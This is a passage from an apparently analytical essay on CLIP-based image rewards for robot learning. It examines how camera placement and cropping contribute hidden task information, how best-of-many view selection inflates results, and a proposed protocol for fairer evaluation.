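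Tu and colleagues' study of Robometer, which had also been trained on robot data before they adapted it, is the more direct test. They filmed the same simulated runs from 17 cameras. Before adaptation, the model's average error on each of the four tasks differed by less than 0.03 between groups of cameras, but it was large for every group, at 0.15 to 0.30. The model was somewhat worse at putting the frames of a run in order when the camera had an unfamiliar field of view. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of frames, was 0.03 to 0.09 lower for these cameras than for cameras in the standard range of directions.

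Further training on ordinary images made Robometer more accurate, but on two tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg, it also made its accuracy depend more on the camera's direction. For pushing a cube, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 with cameras in the training range, but only from 0.26 to 0.16 with cameras far outside it. For picking up a cube, adding the camera geometry reduced the error under a changed field of view by a further 21%, even with only one camera.

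## How much of the success came from the person who set up the view

Someone who tries several camera views and keeps the one that works has helped design the reward, even if they wrote only a sentence. An engineer who writes a reward by hand decides which differences between states should count, such as differences in the distance from gripper to ball. A person who places a camera makes part of the same decision, because a difference that doesn't show in the image can't change the score. Mahmoudieh and colleagues made this choice openly when they prescribed a camera for each spatial relation.

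If a robot has learned to open a drawer from a CLIP reward in one laboratory, the same text prompt may not work when someone reuses it with a camera already fixed to a kitchen wall.

### The information in a choice of view

A person who chooses one of 20 views for each task can pass on at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information through that choice. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

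The real amount is usually lower. Suppose that five of the 20 views suit a given task, the person picks one of the five at random, and all 20 are used equally often across many tasks. The choice gives log₂(20/5), or 2 bits, of information about the task. Using the same view for every task gives no information about any particular task, although that view may still suit the whole set.

Bits measure how far a person narrowed the options, not how much the choice helps. If the arm hides the drawer from one of two cameras, picking the other camera is a one-bit choice, but it may determine whether the robot learns at all.

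A crop can provide more information than a choice among 20 cameras. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels divides into 300 squares, each 32 pixels wide, so centring the crop on the square with the ball provides up to 8.2 bits. For comparison, specifying a position in a cubic metre to the nearest centimetre takes about 20 bits.

In a reaching task, the reward mostly depends on the ball's position, and a crop that always centres the ball supplies it. A score that rises when a gripper appears near the middle will guide the arm to the ball, even if CLIP doesn't recognise the ball or its colour. If the ball moves between episodes and the crop follows it, the crop supplies the new position every time.

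Changing the sentence while keeping the crop would show how much of the success came from the person who chose the crop. For example, a researcher could put a red and a blue ball on the table, centre the crop on the red one and ask for the blue one. If the score still rises as the gripper approaches the red ball, the crop, rather than the sentence, is determining which ball is rewarded.

Fu and colleagues ran a simpler version of this check, without a crop centred on the target. In button-pressing and drawer-opening tasks, they replaced the task description with the word "None", and the agents usually did poorly. A more detailed description, which mentioned the white handle and the green drawer, helped the agents learn faster, so the text contributed something here. However, their method also uses the true task outcome to train two small networks on top of the embeddings, so the result may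 not carry over to a plain CLIP reward.

### The best of 20 useless views

When a person picks the view with the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose the CLIP reward is unrelated to progress in all 20 views, and someone scores each view by the correlation between reward and true progress on 25 independent frames. The correlation is 0 on average, but it varies between views with a standard deviation of 1/√24, or about 0.20. The highest of 20 independent values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best view will show a correlation of about 0.38 by chance alone.

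The table gives the average correlation of the best view when no view contains a signal.

| Views tried | 10 independent frames | 25 independent frames | 100 independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Choosing the best-scoring view also makes views that work look better than they are. If the true correlation is 0.5 in all 20 views and each is measured on 25 frames, the highest measured correlation will average about 0.74.

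These figures assume that the frames are independent of each other and that the views are too. Neither is likely in practice. Dependence between frames raises the figures, while dependence between views lowers them. Consecutive frames of one episode look almost the same, so 25 of them may provide only as much information as 10 independent frames, which would raise the figure for 20 views from 0.38 to 0.60. Taking the frames from many different episodes mostly avoids this.

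Choosing the best view benefits less from luck when the views are related. Two cameras a few degrees apart produce nearly the same errors, and even distant cameras film the same moving arm. If the chance errors in any two views have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 averages 0.27, compared with 0.38 for uncorrelated errors. If all the views are identical, the average is 0 because there is nothing to choose between.

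Luck also affects the results when researchers choose a camera by training policies. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with a simulated humanoid, the best of four fixed cameras beat the average of the four by 133 points out of 1,000 for sitting down and by 10 for standing. Some of the 133 points probably reflect a better view of the chair, but some may be luck, because each camera had only three training runs. Retraining with the winning camera on new random seeds, and counting only those runs, would remove that luck.

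Choosing a camera by eye, before seeing any scores, doesn't inflate the result in this way. The person's choice may still add information about the task, but they can't pick a view because it happened to score well by chance.

The same distinction applies to choosing among trained policies. Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and kept the model with the highest true task reward. They point out that this is difficult on a real robot, where no true reward is available and a person would have to monitor progress. Rocamonde and colleagues kept the policy with the highest CLIP reward, which requires no knowledge of the true outcome.

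### Reasons not to count it against CLIP

Any reward based on images needs a view in which the task is visible. Wang and colleagues list among their assumptions that someone could recognise the task's success from an image or a series of images. A person couldn't judge the robot through a camera that faces the wall either, so this requirement doesn't seem to be a weakness of CLIP in particular.

I find no flaw in this as far as visibility goes, but it doesn't cover every choice of view.

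 That argument stops working once people can see the drawer clearly from ten cameras and the CLIP reward works from only one of them.

Placing a camera is also much less work than coding a reward. Aiming it at a humanoid takes a minute, while a formula for kneeling or sitting in the lotus position has to describe the whole pose. Rocamonde and colleagues chose such tasks because they are hard to specify by hand. The advantage is smaller if the person finds the view by trial and error. One training run took Fu and colleagues about three hours on a workstation, so testing 20 views with five runs each would take about 300 hours for one task. For a task like reaching, writing the distance formula would be quicker.

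Reusing one view across many tasks limits how much the choice of view can help each task. If a person picks one of 20 views for ten tasks, the choice supplies at most 4.3 bits of information, or an average of 0.43 bits per task. Rocamonde and colleagues describe using one fixed camera for all eight of their humanoid tasks, and the humanoid succeeded at five of them in every episode they judged. They had used kneeling to tune the learning settings and compare cameras, so the other seven tasks are better evidence, and the humanoid succeeded at four of those in every judged episode.

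Fu and colleagues' results show that reusing a camera view can lower a robot's success rate. Their method pushed a small cylinder to a goal in 80% of evaluations when the goal stayed in one place, but in only 6% when it moved between episodes. They report that the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the cylinder or the goal, which made the changing-goal task harder. A different camera might have helped, but choosing one for this task would have given the reward extra information about the task.

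Several researchers disclosed their setup choices, and some tested them. Cui and colleagues published score curves from different viewpoints and recommended averaging over several viewpoints where possible. Rocamonde and colleagues compared two cameras. Wang and colleagues described the transparent robot in their main text and the adjusted camera in an appendix.

The work of setting up the view is therefore hidden more in the headline claims than in the papers themselves. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that their method works "without the need for human supervision", and Rocamonde and colleagues say in theirs that they "only provide a single sentence text prompt" for each task. Neither abstract mentions the camera. Both statements are reasonable if they mean that nobody labelled images or wrote a reward formula for training, but a reader could easily take them to mean that nobody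 adapted the set-up to the task.

### Showing people the same frames

When a CLIP reward fails from a particular camera viewpoint, either the image lacked the information or the model failed to use it. Showing the same frames to people can distinguish between these explanations.

Each person sees two frames from one view and the goal sentence, and says which frame is closer to the goal. The pairs come in random order, without video, and the simulator supplies the right answers. CLIP "answers" by giving one of the two frames a higher score. Comparing the two accuracies leads to four possible results:

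| People can rank the frames | CLIP can rank the frames | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The view shows progress, and the model detects it |
| Yes | No | The model missed information that was in the image |
| No | No | The view lacked the information |
| No | Yes | The score follows something that people overlook, such as the arm's posture |

People have to see the image that the encoder receives, after the crop and at 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging it on the screen is fine because that adds no detail. A second round with the original frame would show where the information was lost. If people succeed with the original frame but fail with the encoder's input, the camera captured what they needed and the preprocessing removed it.

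The test needs both easy and hard pairs of images. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into ten groups by their difference in true progress, and their generative model generally labelled pairs more accurately when the difference was larger. A view could therefore pass a test that used only frames from the start and end of a task and still be useless for the last few centimetres. With 200 pairs at each level of difficulty, the standard error for random guessing is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to tell 60% accuracy from chance.

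If both people and CLIP fail, the image may still contain a cue that is too subtle for either. Training a small network to predict true progress from the frames, then testing it on new episodes, can show whether such a cue exists. Roy and colleagues trained SigLIP2 further, which served much the same purpose for the button and drawer tasks.

The closest existing experiment is Rocamonde and colleagues' comparison of four CLIP models on kneeling, in which the larger models agreed better with human labels. All the models scored the same images, so the view can't explain the difference between them. The author who labelled the images could recognise kneeling in them, so the smaller models missed something that was visible.

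This falls short of the full test in three ways. The labels recorded only success or failure, so they don't show whether a person could rank two unfinished poses. Because the labels also served as the ground truth, nobody checked the labeller's own accuracy. The images came from a training run guided by the largest model, so the poses were not a neutral sample.

Rocamonde and colleagues don't say whether the original moving camera made tasks impossible to evaluate for people too or only for CLIP. Rendering the same poses from that camera and having people label them again would help settle this. If people couldn't judge the poses either, any visual reward would have needed the new camera.

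### What researchers report about their cameras

Many papers use a single camera set-up without testing others, and they differ in how much detail they give about it. *CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) rewards a robot for making the right kind of movement at each stage, such as reaching, grasping or pulling. Its model compares the images from before and after an action with descriptions of these movements. The model is not zero-shot, because Dang and Edelkamp fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 samples for each task.

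*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward from R3M, a model trained on videos of people's activities with descriptions. The reward scores how well a sentence explains the change from the first image to the current one. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues use it only to prepare a robot for later training on ordinary task rewards, and combine it with a much larger reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

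| Study | View used for the reward | Who chose it, and why | Different for each task? | Alternatives reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sontakke and colleagues | Third-person view, centre crop of 250 × 250 pixels | Crop matches the video model's training; no reason given for the camera | Not stated in the main text | None in the main text |
| Dang and Edelkamp | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
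| Fu and colleagues | The simulator's camera number 2 | No reason given | Apparently not | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Target near the centre, robot transparent (Meta-World tasks) | The researchers, to give the model good images | Probably, since the targets differ | None |
| Adeniji and colleagues | Not given in the method section | Not given in the method section | Not given in the method section | None in the method section |

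Readers can't tell whether a reported view was the first one tried or the best of 20. The table doesn't show that anyone searched for a camera view that would improve the results. Fu and colleagues may have used a convenient one, and a centre crop that matches a model's training data is a sensible default.

Missing camera details also make failures hard to interpret. Using one camera, Fu and colleagues found that a similarity reward alone solved none of ten Meta-World tasks. Adding a CLIP score to the sparse task reward gave an average success rate of 38%, compared with 37% without it. These results are evidence against plain similarity rewards in that set-up, but a better view might have changed some of them.

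Wang and colleagues tested a CLIP reward on images that they had adjusted for a generative model. They did not look for a view that suited CLIP, so the comparison may understate what a CLIP reward can do.

Explanations of poor results also tend to leave out the camera. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) attributes the accuracy of similarity rewards to the task description and to how well the images match the model's training data. That match depends partly on where someone put the camera.

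During the preparatory training, Adeniji and colleagues changed the objects and the textures of the table, walls and floor between episodes, so their results depend less on one favourable appearance. Researchers could vary the camera in the same way.

### A fairer evaluation

In a fair evaluation, researchers choose the views before anyone sees a score. They state a range of directions, heights, distances, fields of view and crops, then draw perhaps 30 views from it at random. They publish the camera settings, image size and preprocessing so that others can render the same pictures.

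During development, the researchers can use ten of these views to choose the sentence, the strength of any regularization and the rule for cropping. They leave the other 20 unused until these choices are final, and the final scores come from new episodes. If the method picks its own view or crop, it must do so without access to the true outcome.

The next step is a full sweep, which scores the same recorded episodes from all 20 held-out views. With 50 episodes of 50 frames each, this takes 50,000 images. Rocamonde and colleagues trained each humanoid policy for 10 million steps and scored an image for every step, so the sweep would need 0.5% as many images as one of their training runs. The episodes should include failures and clumsy attempts, because a learning robot spends most of its time on those.

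The main results to report are the median and the worst view. The median shows what to expect from an ordinary camera position, and luck affects it much less than it affects the maximum. The worst view is more sensitive to luck, because the lowest of 20 useless views will average −0.38 on 25 independent frames, for the same reason that the highest averages 0.38. To avoid this bias, the researchers can use half of the episodes to identify the worst view and the other half to measure it.

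A random sample will include some unusable views, such as one in which the arm covers the drawer throughout. The test with human raters can identify them. Before scoring, the researchers set a standard, for example that people must rank 80% of the pairs correctly. They then report the results for all views, the results for those that meet the standard, and the number that don't. Without these steps, they could label a view unclear and discard it because they didn't like its results.

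Training policies from all 20 views would take too much computing time for most laboratories. They could instead train policies under four conditions: the best, median and worst views in the sweep, and no visual reward. With five runs per condition at Fu and colleagues' three hours per run, this takes 60 hours per task. These runs are necessary because a reward can rank recorded frames well but be too flat to learn from.

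With a real robot, several fixed cameras can film the same attempts, which gives a smaller sweep of viewpoints without repeating any movements. Researchers who prefer to place one camera by eye should at least report how many positions they tried and whether they had seen any scores before choosing.

Reporting a reward's correlation from both its best and its median view would let readers choose the reward that suits their situation. Suppose one reward reaches a correlation of 0.8 from its best view but only 0.1 from the median one, while another reaches 0.6 and 0.5. Someone with a simulator and a ground-truth reward can search for the good view and use the first, but the second is the better choice if the camera is already mounted.
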